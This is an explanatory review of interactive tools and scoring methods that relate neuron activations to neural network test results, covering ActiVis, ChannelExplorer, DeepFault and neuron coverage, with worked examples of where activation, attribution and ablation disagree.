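# Interactive tools that link neuron activations to a deep network's test results

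## What a neuron's activation can and cannot say about a decision

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or an email, into an output through a very large number of small calculations. The settings of those calculations are learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer. Neurons, also called units, carry out the calculations, and each neuron produces one number for a given input, called its activation. Since at least 2005, researchers have built interactive tools that show activations beside the network's answers. A user picks an input and sees the network's answer and which neurons were strongly active. The usual hope is that these tools will help with practical problems, such as finding out what inside a spam filter led it to block a genuine email.

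A view of neuron activations may not show an engineer why the network gave its answer. An active neuron may have pushed the network towards that answer, or it may be active on nearly every input of that sort and have little to do with the answer. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of visual tools for neural networks, credits the researcher Lipton with the related point that an explanation can show predictions without making clear the mechanism behind them. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes. Plenty of explanations are plausible but not faithful, and they are easy to produce from activations alone.

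### Layers, activations and the test set

Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input as numbers, the last holds the output, and those between are called hidden layers. A neuron in a hidden layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each later layer does the same with the numbers it receives, through to the output.

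*Opening the Black Box* (Tzeng and Ma, 2005) includes a small spam filter among its examples. The network had 82 input nodes, one for each of 82 terms that might occur in an email, then 100 hidden neurons and an output that sorted the email into spam or not spam. It learned its weights from 400 emails that people had labelled. Another 200 labelled emails, 61 of them spam, formed the test set. Each was a test case, an input with a known right answer that was not used in training and served to check the network afterwards.

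Running the test set means feeding in the test cases one by one with the weights held fixed. Normally an engineer keeps only the network's answers and counts the errors. Recording activations means also saving the intermediate numbers. For the spam filter, this would give a table with a row for each of the 200 emails and a column for each of the 100 hidden neurons, along with the right answer and the network's answer for each email. Nearly everything an activation viewer displays comes from a table like this.

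In an image network, a filter is a small set of weights that slides across the whole image and produces an activation at every position. The resulting grid of numbers is called a channel, and image tools usually treat each channel as one unit. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) examined a network whose fifth layer of filters had 256 channels, each a 13-by-13 grid. To get one number per channel, a tool's designer has to summarise the grid, for instance by its largest value. The same problem arises in language models, where a neuron has a separate activation at each word or word fragment.

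### Guessing what a neuron responds to

The easiest way to label a neuron is to look at the inputs that activated it most, its top-activating examples, and find what they have in common. Yosinski and colleagues displayed the top nine training images for each channel. For channel 151 of the fifth layer, all nine showed human faces, although the training data had no category for faces. But the channel also responded to the faces of a cat and of lions, so "human face" would have been too narrow a label. The top nine images for channel 2 were more misleading. They suggested that it detected dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket, and none of the nine contained a flower. Top-activating examples show only a neuron's strongest responses and leave out the inputs that activate it moderately, which may account for most of what it does.

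Feature visualization works without the dataset. The program starts from an initial image, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the chosen unit's activation, shifts the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without correction, this tends to produce unrecognisable images with extreme pixel values and fine repeating patterns. Yosinski and colleagues therefore followed each step with a correction, such as blurring the image slightly or setting faint pixels to zero. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that gave recognisable pictures. The corrections make the pictures much better, but the pictures are then readable partly because of the corrections rather than the neuron. The artificial images for channel 2 did contain traces of flowers, which is a good argument for using both methods together.

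A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, as channel 2 appears to do with dogs and flowers. Researchers disagree about how common such neurons are, and the neuron atlases of 2026 are directly relevant to that question.

### Activation, attribution and ablation

Even a correct label describes only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output. Three kinds of evidence can show a neuron's part in a decision, and they can disagree.

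Activation is whether a neuron was on, and how strongly. Attribution estimates how much that activation contributed to one output. The simplest version multiplies the activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would rise if the activation rose a little. Ablation tests the neuron's effect by setting its activation to zero, or to its average, and running the network again to see what changes. Steering is a similar test, but the experimenter can choose other values, forcing the activation higher or lower than normal to change what the network does.

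Take a network whose last step combines three neurons:

output = 0.1a + 3b − 2c

The answer is yes when the output is above 1. In one test case, a = 10, b = 1 and c = 0.5, so the output is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3 and the answer is yes.

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient | Attribution | Output with the neuron at zero | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| b | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | no |
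| c | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | 4 | yes |

A viewer that ranks neurons by activation puts neuron a first by a wide margin, but removing a does not change the answer, while removing neuron b flips it. Neuron c was also active and pushed the output towards "no", which cannot be seen from its activation. Steering reveals this effect, because forcing c up to 2 makes the output fall to 0.

Attribution gets all of this right here because the formula is a plain weighted sum, so each neuron's attribution exactly equals the drop in output when that neuron is set to zero. In a real network, the relation between a neuron and the output is nonlinear, and the two quantities agree only approximately. Attribution is then a linear estimate of the effect of zeroing the neuron, as *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out. People accept this estimate because it takes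 less computation than ablation, which zeroes the neurons themselves. Ablation needs a separate run for every neuron, and large language models have millions of them, whereas a single backward pass yields every gradient.

Zero is also a questionable baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a unit. The usual alternative is the unit's average over some set of inputs, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the network's answer changes. Suppose that b averages 0.9 across the test set. Replacing its activation of 1 with 0.9 takes the output from 3 to 2.7, and the answer stays yes. Both results are correct. Neuron b is needed for the yes, but its activation on this test case was close to its average, so it can't explain why this case came out differently from others. A third option is to use the neuron's value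 on a contrasting input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat all of these as different strengths of one intervention, with strong steering further along the same scale, and argue that using zero or the average sets a strength that nobody chose.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, used 100 photographs to test a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. They scored its filters in several ways, removed high-scoring filters one at a time, and compared each score with the resulting drop in support for the network's answer. Activation had a correlation of only 0.07 with that drop, while activation times gradient reached 0.92. They acknowledge that the test favors activation times gradient, because removing one filter at a time is nearly a gradient measurement already. That bias doesn't explain activation's low correlation,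 though the test covered only filters that already scored high.

Activation did better in their other experiment. They chose a few filters by each score and trained small classifiers on those filters alone to tell five categories apart, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. Averaged over four such tasks, accuracy was 46.5% with five filters chosen by activation and 56.9% with five chosen by activation times gradient. So strongly active filters do carry information about which category an image belongs to, and a tool that displays them is informative even where removing them would change little.

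### When attribution and single ablations both fail

It would be convenient if the engineer could rank neurons by attribution, confirm the leaders by ablation and stop. A second toy example shows why that isn't safe. Let

output = min(1, a + b)

with a = b = 1. The sum is 2 and the output is capped at 1. Raising or lowering either neuron slightly leaves the sum above 1, so both gradients are zero and so are both attributions. Removing a leaves min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and removing b leaves the same. By every test so far, neither neuron matters. Remove both and the output drops to 0.

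Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used an example of this type to criticise both gradient methods and one-at-a-time removal. The flatness in the example, called saturation, is common in practice. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) took thirty random photographs, scaled each down towards black and tracked the network's score for its top category. For most of them, the score had levelled off by a fifth of the image's full strength. For these images, the gradient at full strength therefore gives little information about how the score reached that level.

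One fix is to average the gradient while raising a and b together from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 for the first half, until the sum reaches the cap, and 0 after that, so the average is 0.5. Each neuron gets an attribution of 0.5, and the two add up to the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues built their score, conductance, on this idea. The approach needs many gradient calculations instead of one, and somebody has to choose the starting point.

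Another fix is to reverse the experiment by starting with both neurons off and restoring one. The output jumps from 0 to 1, which shows that the neuron matters. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call a pair like this an OR gate and show that restoring finds such gates where removing doesn't. An AND gate needs both units to produce the effect, so removal finds the pair but restoring one unit alone does nothing. They recommend using both methods.

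Language models contain backup units that take over when others are removed. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, three attention heads (units larger than neurons that move information between words) help complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with the right name, Mary. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three heads changes the model's margin for the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a unit with no role at all, so no score computed from those three numbers can tell them apart. Identifying such a backup requires removing the main units first and then measuring again.

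The effect of a single neuron can be too small to test. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed neurons from a small reasoning model with about 250,000 neurons and measured how much worse it became at predicting its own worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The typical effect of one neuron was too small for the measurement to detect. When Mishra ranked neurons by importance on two halves of the data, the rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.06). For groups of 100 neurons, the correlation was 0.78.

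By contrast, Ahmad and colleagues found a single neuron in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that accounts for 52.7% of the model's margin when it judges statements true or false. They measured this by giving the neuron the value it has on a matching statement of the opposite kind. I think the two results are compatible because the tasks differ so much. One is a two-way verdict, with a neuron that stood out for separating the two sides, and the other is a long calculation averaged over many words. Other cases fall between these extremes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

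### The first live displays

Most early pictures of neural networks showed the weights but not the data, and Tzeng and Ma combined the two. In their main example, a network decided, point by point, which parts of a head scan were brain. When the user clicked on a point in the scan, a diagram of the network showed the input and output values for that point as colours and the importance of each connection as line thickness. Position and brightness stood out as important inputs for a point outside the brain, while almost every input was important for a point inside it.

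Tzeng and Ma computed importance by multiplying the weights along each route from input to output, so that a strong connection leading into a weak one did not look important. This helped with the spam filter, where "http" appeared in almost all the spam but was also common in ordinary email. Its node was smaller than those for "free" and "need". In another scan network, they deleted the four hidden neurons that the display marked as least important, and the result changed by about 0.5%. That is encouraging, but they did not delete four others for comparison, and if the network had spare neurons, the result might have changed just as little.

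Yosinski and colleagues brought the idea to deep networks ten years later, with a free toolbox that ran on a live webcam. The screen showed every channel of a layer as a grid of small grey images that changed with the scene. Selecting a channel brought up an enlarged view, the nine images that activated it most, and artificial images generated to activate it. Users could hold things up, cover them or move about, and see the activation in a face channel move with a face around the frame. This gives experimental evidence of how the input affects a neuron, but the paper describes no way to switch a channel off and see whether the network's answer changes.

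Browser displays followed, including TensorFlow Playground, a teaching tool that *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017) presents as a way for novices to build intuition without the mathematics. Nearly all of these displays showed one input at a time. Tzeng and Ma's program did accept a set of inputs, but it averaged them and sent the average through the network as a single input. This can mislead, because a neuron's activation for the average input can differ from its average activation across the inputs. For example, if a neuron turns negative sums into zero, sums of 5 and −5 give activations of 5 and 0, which average 2.5. The average of the two sums is 0, which gives an activation of 0.

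A user who sees only one email cannot tell whether a bright neuron is unusual or is bright for every email. *ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) reports from design sessions with more than 15 Facebook engineers and data scientists that going through test cases individually was tedious and sometimes hindered insight. Some of the participants preferred to work with groups of cases.

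## ActiVis: comparing neurons across correct and wrong answers

Some Facebook engineers thought in terms of single test cases and others in terms of groups, so Kahng and colleagues designed ActiVis to show both in one table. They started in April 2016 and spent about a year redesigning the tool, whose first version could show the activations for only one test case at a time. By 2017 Facebook had deployed ActiVis on FBLearner Flow, its internal platform for training models, which was meant for non-specialists as well as machine learning engineers. A model's developer added three function calls to the training program, and a link to ActiVis appeared when training finished.

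### Tracing errors in a question classifier

The paper's main example uses TREC, a public collection of 5,500 questions in six classes, such as location, number and description. A network reads each question and predicts its class. The data and the network are real, but the user, Susan, is invented. The example therefore illustrates how the designers meant people to use ActiVis rather than a real case of someone finding a fault.

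Susan begins with a diagram of the network and clicks on the last hidden layer, which she expects to be closely tied to the network's performance. This opens the neuron activation matrix, a table with a column for each neuron. Each row shows the activations for one question or the average for a group of questions, with darker circles for stronger activations. The table starts with one row for each of the six classes. These rows look quite different from one another, which may mean the network separates the classes well.

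A side panel has a small square for each question, with correctly classified questions on the left and misclassified ones on the right. Each square's colour shows the true class, and its border colour shows the predicted class. Susan sees that the network has misclassified many of the number questions. She adds two correctly classified and two misclassified number questions to the matrix, and their rows look very different.

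Many of the squares have a border showing that the network wrongly predicted "description". Susan reads these questions and finds that they often begin with "What is". Description questions typically begin this way, but "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" asks for a number. She creates a subset of all the questions that begin with "What is", and its average appears as a new row with no clear pattern. She concludes that the network may not have learned to tell the different kinds of "What is" question apart, and she trains new models, for instance with settings that take longer runs of words into account. The example ends without showing whether the new models made fewer errors.

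Susan's best clue came from reading the misclassified questions beside their predicted classes, which she could have done with an ordinary list of errors. The neuron rows added less than they seem to, because a network computes its answer from its last hidden layer, and questions that get different answers must have different activations there. Some difference between the correct and misclassified rows was therefore bound to appear, whatever had caused the errors.

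### Computing the averages

ActiVis calculates the average for every subset with a single matrix multiplication. One matrix, S, has a row for each test case and a column for each subset, with a 1 where the case belongs to the subset and a 0 where it doesn't. The other, A, is the usual table of recorded activations, with test cases as rows and neurons as columns. Here are both for four test cases, two of which the network got right:

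| Test case | S: correct | S: wrong | A: neuron 1 | A: neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Multiplying the transpose of S by A, written SᵀA, adds up each neuron's activations within each subset. The totals are (1.6, 0.4) for the correct cases and (0.6, 1.4) for the wrong ones. Each subset has two cases, so dividing by two gives averages of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). The matrix view would display these averages as shades of grey.

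With n test cases, k subsets and m neurons, the multiplication takes about n × k × m steps, so the time it takes grows in proportion to the number of cases. Kahng and colleagues report that it takes roughly as long as testing the model, and they tried it on a dataset with 5 million training examples. They saved time by recording only the layers a developer had chosen. The side panel normally displayed a sample of about 1,000 cases.

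A test case can belong to several subsets, and users can define a subset by almost any property, including a word in the text, a range of values or the predicted class. They can also sort the neurons by their average activation for one class. When the designers sorted the TREC neurons by the location class, they could easily spot two questions with activation patterns similar to that class's.

In the table above, neuron 2 is much more active for the wrong answers, and it would be natural to suspect it of causing them. But suppose that the network calculates its support for the right class as

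support = 2 × neuron 1 + 0 × neuron 2

Each neuron's average differs by 0.5 between correct and wrong cases, but only neuron 1 affects this support. Neuron 2 might just respond to the words "What is", which happen to be common in the questions the network gets wrong. ActiVis can't show which neuron has an effect, because it neither attributes the output to particular neurons nor lets the user remove one and run the network again. Kahng and colleagues suggest showing gradients in the same table as future work, which they call a straightforward extension. Later researchers used the comparison of passed and failed tests to score each neuron, as in DeepFault, or switched units off to test their effect.

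### What an average hides

A neuron with activations of 0 and 1 for two test cases has an average of 0.5. It appears in the same shade as a neuron with an activation of 0.5 for both cases, even though only the first neuron separates them.

This is a problem for Susan's conclusion about "What is" questions. Her subset mixed questions from several classes, so its average would have blended several patterns even if the network had told the classes apart perfectly. For example, the four cases in the table average (0.55, 0.45), which looks like no pattern, although the correct and wrong cases are far apart. Susan could have tested her conclusion better by splitting the "What is" questions by true class and comparing the rows, which ActiVis allows.

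A researcher at Facebook asked the designers to show more than averages. They first tried adding each neuron's variance and the distribution of its activations, but other researchers warned that these could also mislead by missing patterns across many neurons. For example, two neurons might have activations (0, 0) and (1, 1) in one pair of test cases, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in another. Each neuron is 0 once and 1 once in both pairs, so its average, variance and distribution are the same. But the two neurons rise together in the first pair and move in opposite directions in the second.

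To address this, the designers added a second view, a two-dimensional map with a dot for each test case. They made it with t-SNE, which tries to place cases with similar activations close together. In the TREC example, Susan could see on the map that dots from different classes were mixed together, even though the averaged rows had looked distinct. Pointing at a row in the matrix also highlighted that subset's dots, so a user could check whether they were close together or scattered.

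However, the map has its own distortions. For each case, t-SNE turns the distances to all the other cases into shares that add up to 1. The share for a case at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The program then moves the dots until closeness on the map matches these shares as well as possible. Adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the map, because it multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels out when the program calculates the shares.

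Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) used this fact in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that the map does not always show how strong a grouping is. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between cases in the same group and 9 between cases in different groups, so the other group is three times as far away. Adding 100 to both gives 101 and 109, which makes the other group only about 4% further away. The two datasets can produce exactly the same map, with the same wide gap between the groups.

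They also proved that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the rest, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster, so an engineer looking for odd test cases could miss them. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE displays compact, well-separated groups when they are present, so the map is still a reasonable first look. Rerunning t-SNE is only a partial check. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers change between runs for some datasets, while for others the map is very stable even though it is fitting noise.

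### What three Facebook users found

After the design sessions, Kahng and colleagues recruited three Facebook employees for 60-minute sessions. They spent the first 20 minutes asking participants about their usual work, then introduced ActiVis and had them think aloud as they explored their own text classifiers. The paper uses pseudonyms for all three.

Bob, a software engineer with expertise in language processing, was choosing between models that detect what a person wants, such as a ride. He used the network diagram to see how his model handled padding, the filler that brings texts to a standard length. Then he looked at the layer that processes short runs of words and found that some words produced strong activations, while others he had expected to matter produced little response.

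Dave, a newer engineer, mostly prepared training data. Like Bob, he had his own test cases with known answers, and both liked being able to compare their cases with others in the same class.

Carol, a data scientist with a doctorate in language processing, found that some very different texts had surprisingly similar activations. She also noticed neurons that were not active at all. She took this as a sign that the model could be improved and decided to change some of its training settings.

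These uses of the tool are believable, and an accuracy figure would not reveal Carol's inactive neurons. But the study had no comparison condition, such as giving participants the same errors in a plain list, and it reported no measured outcomes, such as how many faults they found or whether Carol's new settings helped. The paper does describe a better model in a scenario about an invented scientist who trains networks with fewer neurons, but it gives no figures for that model. All three participants worked with text classifiers professionally, so the sessions can't show what the platform's less expert users would have gained.

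### ChannelExplorer

*ChannelExplorer* (Zaman, Wang and Rosen, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026) describes a recent descendant of ActiVis for image networks. The tool has a scatterplot for each layer, again made with t-SNE by default, and a heatmap with a row for each channel and a column for each image, so a class with ten images has ten columns rather than one average. If a channel responds consistently to a class, its row has a dark stripe across that class's columns.

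The tool still has to reduce each channel's grid to one number, and it offers four summaries:

- the square root of the sum of the squared activations
- the sum of the activations above a threshold that the program chooses from the data
- the average activation
- the largest activation

All four ignore minus signs, so positive and negative activations don't cancel out. In a grid containing 3, −3, 0 and 0, the average is 0, but it is 1.5 when minus signs are ignored.

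A user might easily misread the result because, by default, the tool takes its numbers before the network applies the function that turns negative values into zero. A channel full of large negative values would look strongly active even if it passed nothing on to the next layer. Zaman and colleagues compared summaries taken before and after that step and saw no qualitative difference in the patterns. They say they aim to show which classes a channel responds to, rather than its causal effect on later layers.

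The tool compares two images by listing the most active channels for each and calculating the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of channels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list has four channels and they share two, the similarity is 2/6, or about 0.33. Unlike the scatterplot, this method doesn't flatten the data into two dimensions. However, it treats every listed channel equally, however strong its activation, and leaves out channels ranked just below the cutoff.

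Zaman and colleagues call a high overlap between two classes "confusion", whether or not the network mistakes one for the other. In one of their examples, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones had similar activations for coral reefs and cliffs. They suggest that it was responding to stone-like textures in both.

#### Finding mislabelled images

Their clearest success involves ImageNet, a public collection of over a million labelled photographs. They loaded 50 images from its "tiger cat" class, meant for striped domestic cats, into the image classifier InceptionV3. In the later layers, a small group of images sat well away from the others and turned out to be photographs of tigers.

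Many training images in this class are mislabelled. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) ran a separate model on the class's training images, and it classified 23.8% of them as tigers. They consider this a fair estimate of the true proportion.

Other researchers had already found the tigers, though. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) reports finding them by examining typical examples of how networks recognised the class. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) describes a tool for non-experts that offers an even simpler method. One of its views is a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a network gives each answer for each true label. It showed 11 images labelled "tiger cat" that the network had classified as tigers. Anyone who opened them could see, without examining any neurons, that the network was right.

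Activations could help users find labelling errors that a confusion matrix misses. If a photograph of a tiger is mislabelled "tiger cat" and the network has learned to give that answer, the matrix counts it as correct, but the image may still stand apart in the scatterplot. Zaman and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, or how many labelling errors a user would find or miss.

A separate cluster does not always indicate an error. In the "ox" class, one cluster was mostly muskoxen and another was bulls. The "bison" class split into animals in cold and hot surroundings. In every case, someone had to look at the pictures to find out what the separation meant.

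#### Removing channels and testing users

Zaman and colleagues also removed channels from InceptionV3, which gives more direct evidence of what the network depends on. They ranked the channels in one late layer by how differently they responded to different classes. Removing 74% of them, starting with those that separated the classes least, lowered the network's average precision on 50,000 images only from 0.500 to 0.498. Most of that layer's channels were therefore unnecessary for this test, at least while the others remained. The paper's main comparison is with two standard ways of shrinking a different network, but removing the same number of channels at random would have better tested whether the ranking mattered.

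In the user evaluation, nine graduate students each spent an hour using the tool with 25 images from five classes. They had all taken a course in deep learning, although the paper's abstract calls them expert users. Four worked with deep learning, two studied computer science and three came from other fields.

All nine said that white sharks and tiger sharks had the most similar activations and that African dogs were the least confused class. They split five to four over whether Persian cats or white sharks varied most within their class. When they traced confusing images back through the network, they all picked layers from the same broad range.

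In the last task, the facilitator explained how channels contribute to the answer and asked the students to find some that were active for the wrong reasons. Everyone chose channels from the bottom half of the heatmap, and removing all of these left the network's performance unchanged. This may not show that the students could identify unimportant channels. The tool's default order puts the channels that separate the classes least at the bottom, and the earlier experiment had removed 74% of a layer from that end with almost no loss. If the students used the same layer and order, almost any choice from the bottom half would have been harmless.

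As with ActiVis, the researchers did not compare ChannelExplorer with a simpler tool. They planned to record success rates and the time to a first correct hypothesis, but they mainly reported the students' choices and level of agreement. Zaman and colleagues say that using ChannelExplorer effectively requires a solid understanding of neural networks, and that it highlights places to investigate rather than giving a definite diagnosis.

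## DeepFault: ranking neurons by passed and failed tests

ActiVis puts averages for correct and misclassified test cases side by side, and the user has to judge which differences matter. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) turned a similar comparison into a score for each neuron, so that a program could rank the neurons. The method comes from fault localization, a set of techniques for locating bugs in ordinary programs.

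### From lines of code to neurons

Suppose a program passes most of its tests and fails a few. A fault localization tool records which lines of code ran in each test. A line that ran in most of the failed tests and few of the passed ones is a good place to start looking for the fault. The association is only statistical, but the programmer can read the line and see whether it is wrong. The technique is common in automated program repair systems, according to *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026).

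Eniser and colleagues replaced the lines of code with the neurons in a network's hidden layers. A test fails when the network misclassifies the test case, and a neuron counts as active when its activation is above a threshold. They fixed the threshold in advance but don't report its value. Each neuron then has four counts:

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests | a | b |
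| Passed tests | c | d |

They tried three formulas from software debugging for turning these counts into a suspiciousness score:

- Tarantula = [a / (a + b)] / [a / (a + b) + c / (c + d)]
- Ochiai = a / √((a + b)(a + c))
- D* = aᵏ / (b + c), where the user chooses the exponent k

Tarantula compares the share of failed tests in which the neuron was active with the share of passed tests. Ochiai and D* give a neuron a higher score for being active in many failed tests, and a lower score for being inactive in failed tests or active in passed ones. Eniser and colleagues set k to 3. The table below also includes k = 2, and shows three neurons in a test set with four failures and six passes.

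| Neuron | a | b | c | d | Tarantula | Ochiai | D*, k = 2 | D*, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Y | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 2.67 | 10.67 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An engineer would hope to find neuron X, which was active in three of the four failed tests and only one that passed. Neuron Z was active in only one test, which could easily be chance, but Tarantula gives it the maximum score because that test failed.

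Neuron Y was active in every test, so its activity doesn't help predict which tests will fail. Tarantula gives it 0.50, the score for any neuron active in the same proportion of failing and passing tests. But Y still scores fairly high on Ochiai and D* because it was active in every failing test. Raising the D* exponent k gives more weight to the failing tests in which a neuron is active, and at k = 4, Y would rank above X.

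This can matter at realistic sizes too. In a class with 300 failed and 700 passed tests, an always-active neuron has a higher Ochiai score (0.55) than a neuron that is active in 60% of the failures but only 30% of the passes (0.53). Its D* score with k = 3 is more than twice as high. In ordinary software, a line that runs in every test might just load the input file, and a programmer would see that at a glance. Nobody can read a neuron's weights that way, so a ranked list of neurons is much less useful than a ranked list of lines, particularly to someone without expert knowledge. Eniser and colleagues did not test whether people could use DeepFault's rankings.

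### Testing the ranking with altered images

The evaluation of DeepFault used three networks for each of two image collections: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and cars. Each collection has 10,000 test images. The MNIST networks had 150 or 160 hidden neurons and were 95% to 96.6% accurate, while the larger CIFAR-10 networks were 70.1% to 76.1% accurate. The networks had no planted faults, so the failed tests were ordinary misclassifications. DeepFault ranked the neurons separately for each class.

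To check the ranking, the researchers made new test inputs by altering images that the network had classified correctly. As in feature visualization, the program shifted the pixels to raise the activations of chosen neurons, here the most suspicious ones, but it averaged the gradients across those neurons and changed each pixel by at most 10% of its range. For comparison, the researchers did the same with randomly chosen neurons, spread similarly across the layers. The table gives the networks' accuracy on the altered images when the program used ten neurons.

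| Network (fully connected hidden layers) | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 30 | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 25 | 40% | 23% | 26% | 86% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 20 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers of 128 | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 layers of 256 | 47% | 47% | 100% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 layer of 512 | 62% | 88% | 92% | 91% |

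Most of the images looked very similar to the originals, and on MNIST, choosing neurons with any of the formulas hurt the network's performance far more than choosing them at random. On CIFAR-10, D* did no better than random choice. Eniser and colleagues compared layers in only one CIFAR-10 network, where D* had mostly picked neurons in early layers, which they think have less influence on the network's answer.

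Part of the MNIST gap may come from the averaging. The pixel changes that activate ten random neurons often conflict, so they would partly cancel out. The changes for suspicious neurons seem to conflict less, since images altered to activate the top few usually activated the next few as well. Using a single neuron, which avoids this problem, lowered accuracy on the three MNIST networks to 59%, 49% and 39% for a random neuron and to 16%, 20% and 10% for the neuron that Ochiai ranked first. The ranking still beats chance, but altering the images lowers accuracy a lot whichever neuron is used.

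I don't think the experiment supports Eniser and colleagues' conclusion that the suspicious neurons' weights are insufficiently trained. Suppose a network misreads some handwritten 1s as 7s, and one of its neurons correctly detects the horizontal bar of a 7. The misread 1s probably have something like a bar, so the neuron is active in the failed tests and inactive in the passed ones, and it gets a high score. Altering other 1s to activate it would make the network misread those too. But the neuron detects bars correctly, so the fault may lie in how later layers use its output, or in a shortage of such 1s in the training data. The altered images show that a neuron can contribute to an error, but not that its weights are wrong or even that it caused the original errors, since changing the pixels also changes the activations of many other neurons.

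A more direct test would plant a fault and check whether the ranking finds it. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) used both real and planted faults to test four tools that look for faults in the programs that define and train networks. Scoring was still difficult, because a fault can have several valid repairs and earlier evaluations had accepted only one. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that there is still no comprehensive benchmark of real network faults. Without one, it is hard to say how often a neuron ranking correctly locates a fault.

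### Why activity is different from running a line

A line of code either runs or doesn't, but a neuron's activation is a number, so a threshold has to determine whether the neuron counts as active. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 in four failed tests, 0.8 in one passed test and 0.6 in the other five. With a threshold of 0.65, it has the same counts as neuron X and a Tarantula score of 0.82. With a threshold of 0.5 and no change to the network, it is active in all six passed tests and its score falls to 0.43.

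The share of neurons that count as activated depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, rescaled the activations in each layer to run from 0 to 1. Across eight networks, sets of 100 ordinary test images activated on average 86% of the neurons at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2 and 1% at 0.75.

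Inactive neurons can also affect the network's answer. DeepFault's networks used a function that shrinks negative sums to a hundredth of their size instead of setting them to zero, so a neuron below the threshold usually still passes on a nonzero value. A neuron can also cause errors by failing to respond. If a network misreads 7s because its bar detector misses faint bars, the detector is inactive in exactly the tests that fail. Its count a is 0, so all three formulas give it a score of 0 and it ranks as the least suspicious neuron in the network.

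*DeepLocalize* (2021), which proposes a different way to find faults in networks, argues that the usual software techniques can't be applied directly to networks because those techniques don't identify distinct root causes. DeepFault's output fits that criticism, since it was designed to find a set of suspicious neurons rather than a single defect.

### Neuron coverage

Coverage is another idea borrowed from software testing. Programmers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests have run, because a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never runs. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates above a threshold. On three MNIST networks, the full set of 10,000 test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons, which suggested that the standard tests left much of each network untested.

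Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage makes tests better. They generated 2,095 test suites by altering images with two standard methods for fooling networks, while also pushing the networks to activate more neurons. They then correlated coverage with the share of images that fooled the network. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were both positive and strong (at least 0.7), and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, though they don't call it useless. Their results are most relevant to artificial images, because they counted only successful attacks as defects and raised coverage deliberately.

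*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested that coverage-guided tests found errors mainly because they searched for images that fool networks, not because of the coverage. A similar objection could be raised to DeepFault's altered images, although its comparison with a random baseline partly answers it.

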